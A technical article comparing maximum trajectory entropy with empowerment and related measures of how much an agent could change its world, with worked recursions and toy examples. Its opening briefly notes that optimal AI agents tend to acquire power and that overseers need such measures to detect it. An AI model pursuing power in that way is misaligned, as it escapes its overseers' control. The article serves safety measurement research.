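# Trajectory entropy as a measure of how much an agent could change the world, compared with empowerment

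## What do these measures capture, and what must a reader know first?

Maximum trajectory entropy measures how much variety an agent could bring about from its current situation. The score is the unpredictability, in bits, of the course of events if the agent behaves in whichever way makes that course hardest to predict. A robot shut in a bare cupboard scores close to zero, while the same robot in a control room with a thousand switches scores high, even if it never touches one. Researchers have proposed scores of this family both as something for an agent to seek and as a danger signal for its designers to keep low.

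Such a score is attractive because nobody has to know what the agent wants. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, give the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, and they can tell this without imagining every way their lives might go with or without it. Most people would also rather be free than in prison, even before they have any plan for their freedom. Salge and colleagues see both as preferences for being prepared. A cruder version of the idea is "mobility" in Othello, the number of moves open to a player. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, recall that Othello strategy improved greatly when players discovered it. More mobility is better on average, other things being equal, and a player can count moves without knowing how the game will go.

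Counting moves has limits, because two moves may have the same effect, and one move may have different effects on different occasions. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. It does for someone who feels which hand moved, but not for someone who looks only at the page. So anyone counting futures must decide which differences matter and how to treat chance, and much of the disagreement between the measures comes from those two decisions.

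AI safety gives another reason to want a measure that doesn't require specifying a goal, since the goal may be unknown or wrong. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, note that optimal agents tend to acquire power under a wide range of objectives. An overseer therefore needs a way to measure power to notice an AI system amassing it, as does anyone who wants to track how much power people keep as they hand more of their affairs to such systems.

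In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues introduced empowerment, which is roughly the most information that an agent's actions could carry into what it later perceives. In *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013), Wissner-Gross and Freer described a force that pushes a physical system towards states from which its possible paths are most diverse. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues proposed the maximum occupancy principle (MOP) in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, a preprint of May 2022 whose journal version appeared in July 2024. The principle is that agents act to maximise the variety of their own future actions and states. Mylonas (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, extended it to agents that see only part of their world. These researchers all offered their quantity as a drive that might explain animal behaviour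 or that an engineer might build into a machine. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, instead used maximum trajectory entropy as a warning. The higher this "disordering potential" is in a state, the more reason an agent has to avoid that state.

### States, actions and chance

Nearly all of this work describes the world as a Markov decision process, a standard model of choice under uncertainty. For example, a commuter leaves home at eight and can either cycle or take the bus. Cycling always gets her to the office early. The bus gets her there early half the time and late the other half. If she is early, she can go to the café or straight to her desk, but if she is late, she can only go to her desk. The model ends when she reaches the café or her desk.

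The *states* are the situations she can be in: at home, early, late, in the café, at her desk. The *actions* are what she can choose in each state. The *transition probabilities*, written $p(s' \mid s, a)$, give the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Here, $p(\text{late} \mid \text{home}, \text{bus}) = 1/2$. The café and the desk are *terminal states*, after which nothing more happens. The process is a Markov process because these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how she got there. If the past matters, for example because the drivers are on strike this week, the modeller has to include it in the state.

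A *policy*, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always cycle" is part of a policy, and so is "toss a coin between the bicycle and the bus". A *trajectory* is the sequence of states that follows a given state. From home there are three: early then café, early then desk, and late then desk. An *action-state trajectory* also records her actions, so arriving early by bicycle and arriving early by bus count separately, even though the world at nine o'clock is the same. Counted this way, there are five trajectories from home instead of three.

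Papers differ on how long the process runs. Dima and colleagues assume a finite process that never returns to a state it has left, so they can calculate backwards from the end. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues assume the process runs forever and give later steps less weight.

### Measuring variety in bits

The measure of unpredictability comes from Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. For a random quantity $X$ that takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, its *entropy* is

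$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

In plain words, it is the average surprise at learning the outcome. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A choice among eight equally likely options has 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions always suffice to find the answer. In general $n$ equally likely options have $\log_2 n$ bits, which is the most that $n$ options can have, and a certain outcome has none. (Some authors, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues among them, use natural logarithms and get *nats*; one nat is about 1.44 bits.)

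Suppose the commuter tosses a fair coin each morning to choose between the bicycle and the bus. She then arrives early three times in four, so the entropy of her arrival is 0.81 bits. It is less than 1 bit because an onlooker who always guesses "early" will usually be right.

*Conditional entropy* is the uncertainty about one thing that remains, on average, once you know another:

$$H(Y \mid X) = -\sum_x p(x)\sum_y p(y \mid x)\log_2 p(y \mid x).$$

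If you know that she cycled, you have no uncertainty about her arrival, and if you know that she took the bus, you have one bit. She does each half the time, so the average uncertainty is 0.5 bits. This half bit is environment noise, the randomness that her choice of action does not determine.

The *chain rule* splits the entropy of a pair into two parts, and by repetition it splits the entropy of a whole trajectory into steps:

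$$H(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y \mid X), \qquad H(S_1,\dots,S_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} H(S_t \mid S_1,\dots,S_{t-1}).$$

The uncertainty about a sequence is the sum of the uncertainties about each step, given the steps before it. Every step-by-step formula for trajectory entropy uses this rule. If the commuter tosses a second coin to choose between café and desk whenever she is early, her arrival contributes 0.81 bits. The second coin contributes 1 bit when she tosses it, which happens three days in four, so it adds 0.75 bits on average. The whole trajectory has 1.56 bits.

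The rule that variety adds up over time is also the best argument for choosing entropy over other measures of variety. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues set three conditions for a measure of how much of the space of possible paths an agent occupies. Rare paths should score higher than common ones, the score should change smoothly with probability, and the total for a path should be the sum of the totals for its parts. They found that only entropy meets all three. The third condition matters most. A plain count of possible paths meets the first two, since scoring each path as one divided by its probability gives an average equal to the number of paths. It fails the third because one coin toss has two possible outcomes, but three tosses have eight possible sequences rather than six. The entropy of a fair toss is one bit, and the entropy of three tosses is three bits. The argument for entropy therefore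 depends on accepting that variety should add up over time.

Next comes a way to compare two sets of probabilities. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* of $P$ from a reference $Q$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The divergence measures how far $P$ departs from $Q$. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, and swapping them generally changes the result. The commuter's arrivals, three quarters early and one quarter late, diverge from an even split by 0.19 bits, which is the difference between the even split's entropy of 1 bit and her 0.81 bits. With $n$ options and an even reference, the divergence is always $\log_2 n - H(P)$. Plain entropy therefore already contains a reference that treats every distinct item alike, and a different reference would give a different ranking of states.

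The last two quantities concern influence. *Mutual information* is the amount that one thing tells you, on average, about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

For the coin-tossing commuter, the mutual information is 0.81 minus 0.5, or 0.31 bits. A colleague who knows only her arrival time learns that much about how she travelled. Mutual information is symmetric, so knowing how she travelled gives the same amount of information about her arrival time. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) gives an equivalent definition as a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the two variables are from being independent.

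*Channel capacity* is the largest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities can achieve while the link from input to output stays as it is:

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y).$$

In engineering, capacity is the most information that a noisy line can reliably carry. Suppose the commuter wants to send her colleague messages through her arrival times alone. She can send the most, 0.32 bits per morning, by taking the bus on 40 per cent of days. Choosing by a fair coin would send slightly less, because she would take the bus, the noisy option, more often. Empowerment is a capacity of this kind, with the agent's actions as the input and later states or observations as the output.

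### What an agent could do and what it does

Mutual information depends on how the commuter behaves. Capacity does not, since the maximum runs over all the ways in which she might behave, and what remains is a fact about bicycles and buses. Maximum trajectory entropy has the same form:

$$\max_{\pi}\; H^{\pi}(S_1, S_2, \dots \mid s_0),$$

where $H^{\pi}$ is the entropy of the trajectory from the state $s_0$ under the policy $\pi$.

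Suppose the commuter cycles every day and goes straight to her desk. Her actual trajectory entropy is zero. But she could take the bus on two days out of three, which would make her late on one day in three, and toss a coin to decide whether to visit the café whenever she is early. All three trajectories would then be equally likely, with an entropy of $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits, the maximum for three trajectories. Being at home at eight o'clock therefore scores 1.58 bits, whatever her habits are.

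Weaver made a similar point about messages in his introduction to Shannon's theory when he wrote that information relates "not so much to what you do say, as to what you could say". In *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv suggest picturing an agent without its controller, so that only the "empty shell" of its body is left to study. The behaviour that attains the maximum therefore does not predict what the agent will do. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call it "a device for scoring the state", and *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) calls it a "probing policy". Salge and colleagues stress that even an agent that seeks out high empowerment only works out how it *could* affect the world, and does not go on to act at random.

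The score is meant to be independent of how an agent actually behaves, because it serves as a safety criterion. Dima and colleagues want to keep an agent away from states in which it could make events very unpredictable "because of an internal failure, or if it wanted to", and a record of good behaviour gives little assurance against either. As a result, the score cannot distinguish a dangerous agent from one that is merely capable. For example, a careful driver and a drunk driver get the same score if they are in the same car on the same road.

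Two of the four lines of work fit this picture less well. An agent that follows the maximum occupancy principle carries out the maximising policy itself, so what it could do is also what it does. Causal entropic forces involve no policy to maximise over. Wissner-Gross and Freer take the entropy of the paths that a system would follow under its own random dynamics, with random kicks from a heat bath. If the system and its surroundings are both deterministic, the force vanishes. Their measure still describes what could happen, not what the system does once the force acts on it. But for a particle in a box, it rates each position by how much room there is for random drift, which may be much less than what a skilled controller could achieve from there.

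## How is the largest trajectory entropy defined and computed?

In a finite world without loops, we can find the agent's policy with the least predictable consequences in a single pass through the states, starting from the end. We don't have to search through the agent's infinitely many policies.

A robot stands in a hall with three doors, each leading to a different room. The first room has one exit, the second has two and the third has four. Each exit leads to a different place outside, where the process ends. The robot cannot turn back, and nothing happens by chance. A trajectory from the hall is therefore a room followed by a place outside, and there are seven trajectories.

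The room with one exit scores 0 bits because the future there is certain. The room with two exits scores 1 bit and the room with four scores 2 bits, because the robot can choose evenly among the exits. In the hall, the robot maximizes entropy by taking the doors to these three rooms with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. All seven trajectories are then equally likely, and their entropy is $\log_2 7$, or 2.81 bits, the most that seven trajectories can have. If the robot instead chose evenly among the doors, the door would contribute $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits, and an even choice of exit would add 1 bit on average, for a total of 2.58 bits. This total is lower because the trajectory through the one-exit room would have probability 1/3, while each of the four through the four-exit room would have probability 1/12.

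The robot can also favor the third door too much. If it always takes that door, the entropy falls to 2 bits, because its choice of door is then predictable. The best policy balances the unpredictability of the next step against that of all later steps.

### From the definition to the recursion

Dima and colleagues define the disordering potential of a state $s_t$ as the Shannon entropy of the state trajectory $S_{>t} = (S_{t+1}, S_{t+2}, \dots)$ under whichever policy makes that entropy largest. For a policy $\pi$, the entropy is

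$$H^{\pi}(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_{s_{>t}\mid s_t,\pi}\big[-\log \Pr(s_{>t}\mid s_t,\pi)\big].$$

To compute this average surprise, Dima and colleagues alternate between a score for being in a state and a score for having chosen an action there:

$$H^{\pi}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\big[-\log \pi(a\mid s) + H^{\pi}(s,a)\big],$$

$$H^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\big[-\log p(s'\mid s,a) + H^{\pi}(s')\big],$$

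with $H^{\pi}(s) = 0$ in terminal states. The term $-\log \pi(a\mid s)$ is the surprise at the agent's choice, and $-\log p(s'\mid s,a)$ is the surprise at how the environment responds.

It remains to find the best policy. Suppose you already know the largest entropy from every state that could come next. Then $H(s,a)$ is simply a number for each action, which we can write as $h_a$, and the only open question is how likely to make each action. The task is to choose probabilities $p_a$ that add up to 1 and maximise

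$$f(p) = \sum_a p_a\,(h_a - \log p_a).$$

This is a job for a Lagrange multiplier, the standard device for maximising under a constraint. At the maximum, moving a sliver of probability from one action to another must leave $f$ unchanged, so the derivative of $f$ must be the same constant $\lambda$ for every action:

$$h_a - \log p_a - 1 = \lambda \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_a = \frac{e^{h_a}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_b e^{h_b}.$$

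This is a *softmax* policy: the probability of an action grows exponentially with the entropy of what follows it. Since $\log p_a = h_a - \log Z$, the bracket $h_a - \log p_a$ equals $\log Z$ for every action, and so does its average. The value of the state is therefore

$$H(s) = \log \sum_a \exp H(s,a).$$

Replacing $e$ with 2 gives the entropy in bits instead of nats. For the hall, the largest entropy is $\log_2(2^0 + 2^1 + 2^2) = \log_2 7 \approx 2.81$ bits, and the best policy still takes the doors in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4. Under that policy, the surprise of taking a door plus the uncertainty that remains after it is the same for every door. For example, it is 2.81 + 0 bits for the first door and 0.81 + 2 bits for the third.

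A reader might worry that the Lagrange condition has found a minimum, or only one maximum among several. Rearranging $f$ removes the worry:

$$f(p) = \log Z - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p \,\|\, \text{softmax}\big).$$

The divergence is positive unless $p$ is the softmax policy, so only the softmax policy attains the maximum, $\log Z$. Any other policy falls short of the maximum by its divergence from the softmax policy. For example, choosing each door with equal probability gives a divergence of 0.22 bits, which is the gap between 2.58 and 2.81.

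The calculation runs backwards. Terminal states score zero, which fixes the states just before them, and so on until the start. Substituting one equation into the other gives a single formula that scores actions only:

$$H(s,a) = \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\Big[-\log p(s'\mid s,a) + \log \sum_{a'} \exp H(s',a')\Big].$$

In this shorter form, the inner sum runs over the actions in the *next* state, and the whole inner term must be zero if that state is terminal. Otherwise the formula counts choices after the process has ended.

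Because of the exponentials, the most varied branch dominates the score. A fourth door, to a room with one exit, would raise the hall from 2.81 to 3 bits. If that room had 64 exits instead, the hall would score 6.15 bits, only slightly more than the room's own 6 bits. This is reasonable for a danger signal, since one switch with vast consequences should matter more than many switches with small ones. However, it makes a state's score depend heavily on whether the modeller has included its most varied branch.

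Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) had already derived a softmax recursion of the same shape in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, to predict how people and machines make decisions. They required the predicted behaviour to match what they had observed. Their recursion has no term for the surprise at the environment's response, because they maximised only the uncertainty about the actions, given the states seen so far. They also showed that the probability of any sequence of states and actions is the product of one part from the policy and one from the environment. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the entropy splits into the same two parts. This is why the two surprise terms in the recursion of Dima and colleagues add.

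*Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2023) gives the full recursion, with both terms, for agents that explore without any reward. It treats the entropy of the environment's response to an action as a reward for that action, and adds a bonus for random choice. The paper credits the idea of path entropy to Ekroot and Cover, who introduced it in 1993 for random processes with a fixed start and end. Tiapkin and colleagues include the actions in a trajectory, a difference in definition that will matter below.

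### What the calculation assumes

Dima and colleagues assume a finite, acyclic world and an agent that fully observes its state. The calculation also requires the transition probabilities. Dima and colleagues suggest that other parts of their method could use reinforcement learning when these probabilities are unknown, but they note that criteria based on information theory would still require the system to learn them.

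The ban on loops does more than make the calculation convenient. Savas, Ornik and colleagues (2018), in *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, give the example of an agent that can either stay where it is or leave for good. If it leaves with probability $\delta$ at each step, only its time of departure is uncertain, and the entropy of the trajectory is

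$$\frac{-\delta\log_2\delta-(1-\delta)\log_2(1-\delta)}{\delta}.$$

This is 2 bits for $\delta = 1/2$, 4.7 bits for $\delta = 1/10$ and 8.1 bits for $\delta = 1/100$. The entropy grows without limit as the agent leaves less often, but drops to zero if it never leaves. No policy is therefore best, and Savas and colleagues call the maximum *unbounded*. They call it *infinite* when a policy can attain infinite entropy, as when an agent moves at random between two states forever. They prove that the maximum is finite only if every group of states in which the agent could stay forever is one that it cannot leave and in which every next state is certain.

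A modeller can remove loops by including a clock in the state and stopping it after a fixed number of steps. The hall at noon and the hall at one o'clock are then different states, and the score depends on when the clock stops. Tiapkin and colleagues do the equivalent by computing a separate value for each step of an episode.

Dima and colleagues also assume a single set of actions for the whole world, so every state before the end offers the same ones. This assumption looks harmless, though the hall described above does not fit it, since the hall has three doors while its rooms have one, two or four exits.

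### Actions with the same effect

The hall fits if the robot carries a panel with four buttons everywhere. In the room with four exits, each button opens a different one. In the room with two exits, two buttons open each exit. In the room with one exit, all four buttons open it. In the hall, two buttons open the first door, one opens the second, and one opens the third. The building has not changed, and there are still seven trajectories.

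The recursion of Dima and colleagues now gives different numbers. In each room, every button leads to a terminal state with certainty, so $H(s,a) = 0$ for all four buttons and the room scores $\log_2 4$, or 2 bits. Even the room with one exit, where the robot cannot affect anything, gets this score. In the hall, each of the four buttons leads to a room that scores 2 bits, so the hall scores $\log_2(4 \times 2^2)$, or 4 bits. These scores would be the same if the rooms had other numbers of exits, or if all three doors led to the same room.

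The cause is the term $-\log \pi(a\mid s)$, which measures the surprise at the action even when the action makes no difference to the state. The recursion therefore computes the largest entropy of the action-state trajectory. This is correct in the setting of Tiapkin and colleagues, where trajectories include actions, but it does not match a definition in terms of states alone.

Dima and colleagues include actions in their general definition of a trajectory, but they define disordering potential using the *state* trajectory, and their stated concern is that the agent could bring the environment into disorder. Their corrected version of February 2025 keeps both the definition and the recursion. The mismatch is derived here from their equations, not taken from a published correction, and a reader can check it by hand in the hall example.

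The recursion gets the softmax policy wrong as well as the entropy value. With four buttons everywhere, the policy presses each button equally often, so the robot takes the first door half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. The doors contribute 1.5 bits and the exits 0.75 bits, which gives the state trajectory an entropy of 2.25 bits. The policy is supposed to maximize this entropy, but 2.25 bits is below both the true maximum of 2.81 bits and the 4 bits that the recursion gives.

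When nothing in the environment is random and every trajectory has the same length, the action-state score is the number of steps left multiplied by the logarithm of the number of actions. Tiapkin and colleagues prove that, without randomness in the environment, the maximising policy picks evenly among the actions at every step. The score therefore depends on the time left, not on what the actions do. For example, suppose a corridor is ten steps long with a single exit, and every button moves the robot one step forward. Only one thing can happen there, but the corridor scores 20 bits, five times as much as the hall.

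*Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) describes the same problem for learning agents that receive a bonus for acting unpredictably. In its simplest example, two of three actions lead to one state and the third leads to another. An agent that chooses evenly among the actions reaches the first state two times in three, which gives 0.92 bits of uncertainty about the next state. If it treats the two duplicates as one action, it can reach each state half the time and get the full 1 bit. Baram and colleagues also built a grid of four rooms in which the agent had to get from the bottom right to the top left but had many copies of the action "right". They report that correcting for duplicates helped, and was crucial where duplicates were present. They think it is rare in practice for every action to have a distinct result.

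### A recursion for states alone

To match the definition, go back to the chain rule and apply it only to states. If the agent chooses its actions in state $s$ with probabilities $p_a$, the next state has the distribution

$$q(s') = \sum_a p_a\, p(s'\mid s,a),$$

a mixture of the distributions that belong to the individual actions. The entropy of the state trajectory is the entropy of the next state plus the average entropy of what follows it. What follows does not depend on how the agent reached $s'$, so the agent should make it as large as possible from every $s'$. This gives the state recursion:

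$$V(s) = \max_{p}\; \sum_{s'} q(s')\big[-\log q(s') + V(s')\big],$$

with $V(s) = 0$ in terminal states. The only change is that the surprise at the action and the surprise at the response have given way to a single term, the surprise at the next state.

Without randomness, the agent can give the reachable next states any probabilities it likes. The Lagrange argument then applies unchanged, with next states in place of actions:

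$$V(s) = \log \sum_{s' \text{ reachable from } s} \exp V(s').$$

Each next state appears once in the sum, however many actions lead to it. Let $N(s) = \exp V(s)$. Then $N(s)$ is 1 in a terminal state, and in any other state it is the sum of $N(s')$ over the reachable next states. Path counts follow the same rule, since the number of paths from a state is the total number of paths from its possible next states. So without randomness, $V(s)$ is the logarithm of the number of distinct paths from $s$, while the action-state recursion gives the logarithm of the number of distinct action sequences. The results for the robot with four buttons are as follows.

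| Place | Distinct paths | State recursion | Action-state recursion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room with one exit | 1 | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Room with two exits | 2 | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Room with four exits | 4 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Hall | 7 | 2.81 bits | 4 bits |
| Ten-step corridor | 1 | 0 bits | 20 bits |

Savas and colleagues had already worked with the entropy of states alone, using the same mixture of next-state distributions. They calculate it forwards instead of backwards, multiplying the entropy of the next step in each state by the expected number of visits to that state and adding up the results. Under the best policy in the hall, the choice of door has an entropy of 1.38 bits. The robot visits the room with two exits two times in seven, where the choice of exit adds 1 bit, and the room with four exits four times in seven, where it adds 2 bits. The sum is again 2.81 bits. One of their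 examples has three possible paths, and the best policy makes them equally likely by choosing between its first two actions with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. They wanted policies for robots whose routes an observer could not predict, but they also mention a use closer to a danger signal, since the same maximum is the most information that an adversary could leak from a piece of deterministic software.

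Conditioning each step's entropy on the state before it avoids counting the same uncertainty twice. Tiapkin and colleagues also study *visitation entropy*, the sum of the unconditional entropies at each step, which they define for pairs of states and actions. Applied to states alone in the hall, it would be 1.38 bits for the room plus 2.81 bits for the place outside, or 4.19 bits. This counts the room twice, because knowing the place outside is enough to tell which room the robot came through. Visitation entropy is never lower than trajectory entropy, and a policy that maximises one need not maximise the other.

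### When the two recursions agree

For any given policy, the action-state entropy of a step exceeds its state entropy by

$$H(A \mid s, S'),$$

the uncertainty about the action that remains for an onlooker who sees both the old state and the new one. If the robot with four buttons presses them evenly, the onlooker cannot tell which of two buttons opened the first door, and cannot tell anything about the button pressed in the room beyond it. Over the whole trajectory, this hidden uncertainty averages 1.75 bits, the difference between 4 and 2.25.

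The two recursions therefore agree exactly when the onlooker can always tell the action from the next state, which means that no two actions in the same state can lead to the same next state. The softmax policy gives every action some probability, so if two actions overlap in a state the agent could reach, the onlooker is left with some uncertainty about the action, and the action-state score is higher than the state score. Baram and colleagues prove that their versions of the two entropies coincide in worlds without randomness if no two actions share a next state. The original hall meets this condition because each door and each exit has its own action, so the action-state recursion gave the right answer there.

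When actions have random effects, they can overlap without being duplicates. Suppose the original hall had a fourth action that opens one of the three doors at random, with equal chances. No other action has the same effect, but the robot could already achieve it by choosing a door at random itself. The state recursion still gives 2.81 bits. In the action-state recursion, the new action scores $\log_2 3 + 1$, or 2.58 bits, which adds 6 to the sum inside the logarithm. The hall's score rises from $\log_2 7$ to $\log_2 13$, or 3.70 bits.

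The commuter of the previous section is a similar case, since she can arrive early by bicycle or by bus. The action-state recursion gives her 1 bit for cycling and 1.5 bits for the bus, so the value of being at home is $\log_2(2^1 + 2^{1.5})$, or 2.27 bits. The state recursion gives $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits, because she has three possible state trajectories.

Merging actions would not solve her case, because cycling and taking the bus have different effects. Merging is exact in worlds without randomness, where Baram and colleagues show that their corrected bonus equals ordinary action entropy after redundant actions are merged. Another partial remedy is to weight the actions by a reference prior, so that duplicates share the weight of a single action.

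The state recursion costs more to compute. The action-state recursion needs only one sum per action and per state, while the state recursion generally has no softmax formula once randomness enters, because the agent can no longer give the next states any probabilities it likes. It has to solve a small maximisation in each state instead. The function to maximise is concave, meaning that it has no false peaks, and a simple test identifies the solution. Every action that the best policy uses must satisfy

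$$\sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\big[-\log q(s') + V(s')\big] = V(s),$$

and for every action that it leaves out, the left-hand side must be no larger than $V(s)$. The commuter passes this test when she takes the bus on two days out of three: the left-hand side is 1.58 bits for the bicycle and 1.58 bits for the bus. Savas and colleagues solve for all states together as one convex optimisation problem, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the model.

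A designer could instead keep the action-state recursion and treat its result as an upper bound. It never understates the entropy of the state trajectory, so a low score would mean that this entropy is also low. But low scores are rare when the same actions are available in every state. An agent that presses one of four buttons at random at each step produces 2 bits per step in any world, so with at least ten steps to go, the action-state score cannot fall below 20 bits, even in the bare corridor. The absolute score is then not very informative, and the ranking can also be wrong, since the corridor is rated more dangerous than the hall.

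Whether to count actions also depends on the purpose. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues include them in the maximum occupancy principle because they are describing an agent that values variety in its own behaviour. If four buttons all open the same door, such an agent might still care which one it presses, but someone who wants to know how much the agent could change the world has no reason to count that choice.

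## How do the reference prior and the time horizon change the number?

The state recursion counts each distinct path once, so its result depends on which situations the modeller treats as distinct. Suppose the one-exit room leads to a courtyard with a faulty lamp, which is on half the time whatever the robot does. The modeller could describe the courtyard as a single state or as two, one with the lamp on and one with it off. Using two states raises the one-exit room from 0 bits to 1 and the hall from 2.81 bits to $\log_2(2+2+4)$, or 3 bits, even though the building is the same.

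Now suppose a modeller divides the courtyard into a thousand paving stones and lets the robot stop on any of them. The one-exit room and the hall both score just under 10 bits. The one-exit room, which had looked the safest, now looks the most dangerous, and the other two rooms hardly affect the hall's score.

Using the same level of detail everywhere doesn't solve the problem. Splitting every room and every place outside in two adds one bit for each remaining step. The four-exit room has one step left, so it rises from 2 bits to 3. The hall has two steps left, so it rises from 2.81 bits to 4.81, and the difference between them grows from 0.81 bits to 1.81.

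### Coordinates and Jaynes's reference measure

This problem is harder to avoid in continuous spaces, where the usual formula replaces the sum with an integral over a probability density, $-\int p(x)\log p(x)\,dx$. If an agent can put a quantity anywhere in an interval, the formula's largest value is the logarithm of the interval's width, which depends on the units.

Two dials control how fast a lamp blinks. The fast dial sets the time between blinks anywhere from 1 to 3 seconds, and the slow dial sets it anywhere from 5 to 10 seconds. In seconds, the ranges have widths of 2 and 5, so the fast dial scores 1 bit and the slow dial 2.32 bits. In blinks per second, the fast dial covers 1/3 to 1 and the slow dial 0.1 to 0.2. The scores are now −0.58 bits and −3.32 bits, so switching from times to rates has reversed their order. Switching from seconds to milliseconds would not do this, because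 it raises both scores by the same amount.

Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, argued that the integral was never the right formula. Shannon's theorem covers only discrete distributions, so Jaynes started from discrete points and let them become denser and denser. In the limit he got

$$H_c = -\int p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{m(x)}\,dx,$$

where $m(x)$ is proportional to the density of the points. A change of coordinates alters $p$ and $m$ in the same way, so the ratio stays the same and so does the entropy.

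The conclusions now depend on the choice of $m$, as Jaynes acknowledged. He observed that, up to a constant, $m$ is the prior of someone who knows nothing about $x$ except its range. To find this prior, he looked for changes that leave the problem looking the same. For example, if a change of scale makes the problem look different to you, you already knew something about the scale. Jeffreys had earlier proposed the weight $1/x$ for a positive quantity, which gives the same result whether one works with $x$ or with any power of it. A rate is a time to the power −1, so with this weight the two descriptions of the dials agree. The fast dial covers a factor of 3 and the slow dial a factor of 2, so the fast dial scores 0.66 bits more in either description.

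A finite model has no integral, but the modeller still has to choose the grid. The slow dial has more states than the fast one if the modeller puts a state at every tenth of a second, but fewer if the modeller spaces the states evenly in blinks per second.

Jaynes reported that in years of routine use he had not found a discrete problem where maximum entropy gave an unreasonable result. One of his examples is an impurity atom that can sit at any of $n$ sites in a crystal. Physics fixes the sites, so it makes sense to weight them equally. But in a model of a robot in a building, the modeller chooses the states, so equal weights don't have this justification.

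### Weights on the states

Jaynes's measure has a simple counterpart in a finite world. Each state $s'$ gets a positive weight $\mu(s')$, and the state recursion compares the probability of the next state with its weight:

$$V_\mu(s) = \max_{p}\sum_{s'} q(s')\left[-\log\frac{q(s')}{\mu(s')} + V_\mu(s')\right].$$

As before, $q(s')$ is the probability of the next state under the action probabilities $p$, and terminal states have a value of zero. If every weight is 1, this is the plain state recursion. The weights $\mu$ are a *reference prior*, but they need not add up to 1.

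Without randomness, the Lagrange argument gives

$$V_\mu(s) = \log\sum_{s'\text{ reachable from }s}\mu(s')\exp V_\mu(s').$$

Let the weight of a path be the product of the weights of its states. The value of $s$ is then the logarithm of the total weight of the paths from $s$. Plain entropy gives each path a weight of 1, so the total is the number of paths.

In the hall, suppose the four exits of the largest room open onto the same pavement, a metre apart. Someone who regards them as near-duplicates can give each a weight of 1/4 and leave all other weights at 1. The room's four paths then have a total weight of 1, and its score falls from 2 bits to 0. The hall's score falls from 2.81 bits to

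$$\log_2\left(1 + 2 + 4\times\tfrac14\right) = 2\text{ bits}.$$

The best policy also changes, from taking the doors in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 to 1 : 2 : 1. The robot's trajectory now has a plain entropy of 2.5 bits. The weights subtract 2 bits whenever the robot goes through the four-exit room, which happens a quarter of the time, so they subtract 0.5 bits on average and leave 2 bits.

Weights make it possible to split a state without changing the total. If the agent controls which copy it reaches and the copies have the same future, the modeller can divide the old weight among them in any proportions. If chance decides between the copies, the modeller must divide the weight in proportion to their probabilities. In the courtyard, weights of 1/2 for "lamp on" and "lamp off" subtract exactly the bit that the lamp adds. But if the lamp is on nine times in ten, equal weights give the one-exit room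 −0.53 bits, and weights of 0.9 and 0.1 bring it back to zero.

Jaynes's measure is a prior probability, but a danger signal should not weight states by how common they are, because rare, dangerous states would then lower the score when they should raise it. Suppose the one-exit room leads to the controls of a reactor, where people hardly ever go, and the controls therefore get a weight of 1/1000. The robot then gets its lowest score in the building, −9.97 bits, in the one-exit room, right next to the reactor. The hall's score also falls, to 2.59 bits. With a weight of 1000, both would score just under 10 bits.

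The weight should therefore reflect how much a difference matters. A weight of 1000 means that reaching the controls counts as much as reaching a thousand ordinary places. Weighting makes the measure more useful as a warning, but it loses some of its original appeal because we now have to specify what people care about, even though we still don't need to know what the agent wants.

### Why a reference policy gives zero

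Reinforcement learning often uses a different kind of reference. Instead of weighting states, the designer specifies a *reference policy* $\rho(a\mid s)$, which gives the probability of each action if the agent behaves in some default way. In every state these probabilities add up to 1. Putting them into the action-state recursion gives

$$R(s) = \max_p\sum_a p_a\left[-\log\frac{p_a}{\rho(a\mid s)} + R(s,a)\right] = \log\sum_a\rho(a\mid s)\exp R(s,a).$$

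In a world without randomness, every action in the last state before the end has $R(s,a)=0$. The sum is then $\sum_a\rho(a\mid s)=1$, and its logarithm is zero. Each earlier state also scores zero, back to the start. The hall, its three rooms and the ten-step corridor therefore all score zero under any reference policy.

The score of a policy is now the negative of the Kullback-Leibler divergence of its action sequences from those of the reference policy. A divergence is never negative, so the score is never positive, and the agent can always reach zero by following the reference policy. The maximum is therefore zero in every state and can't be used to compare them.

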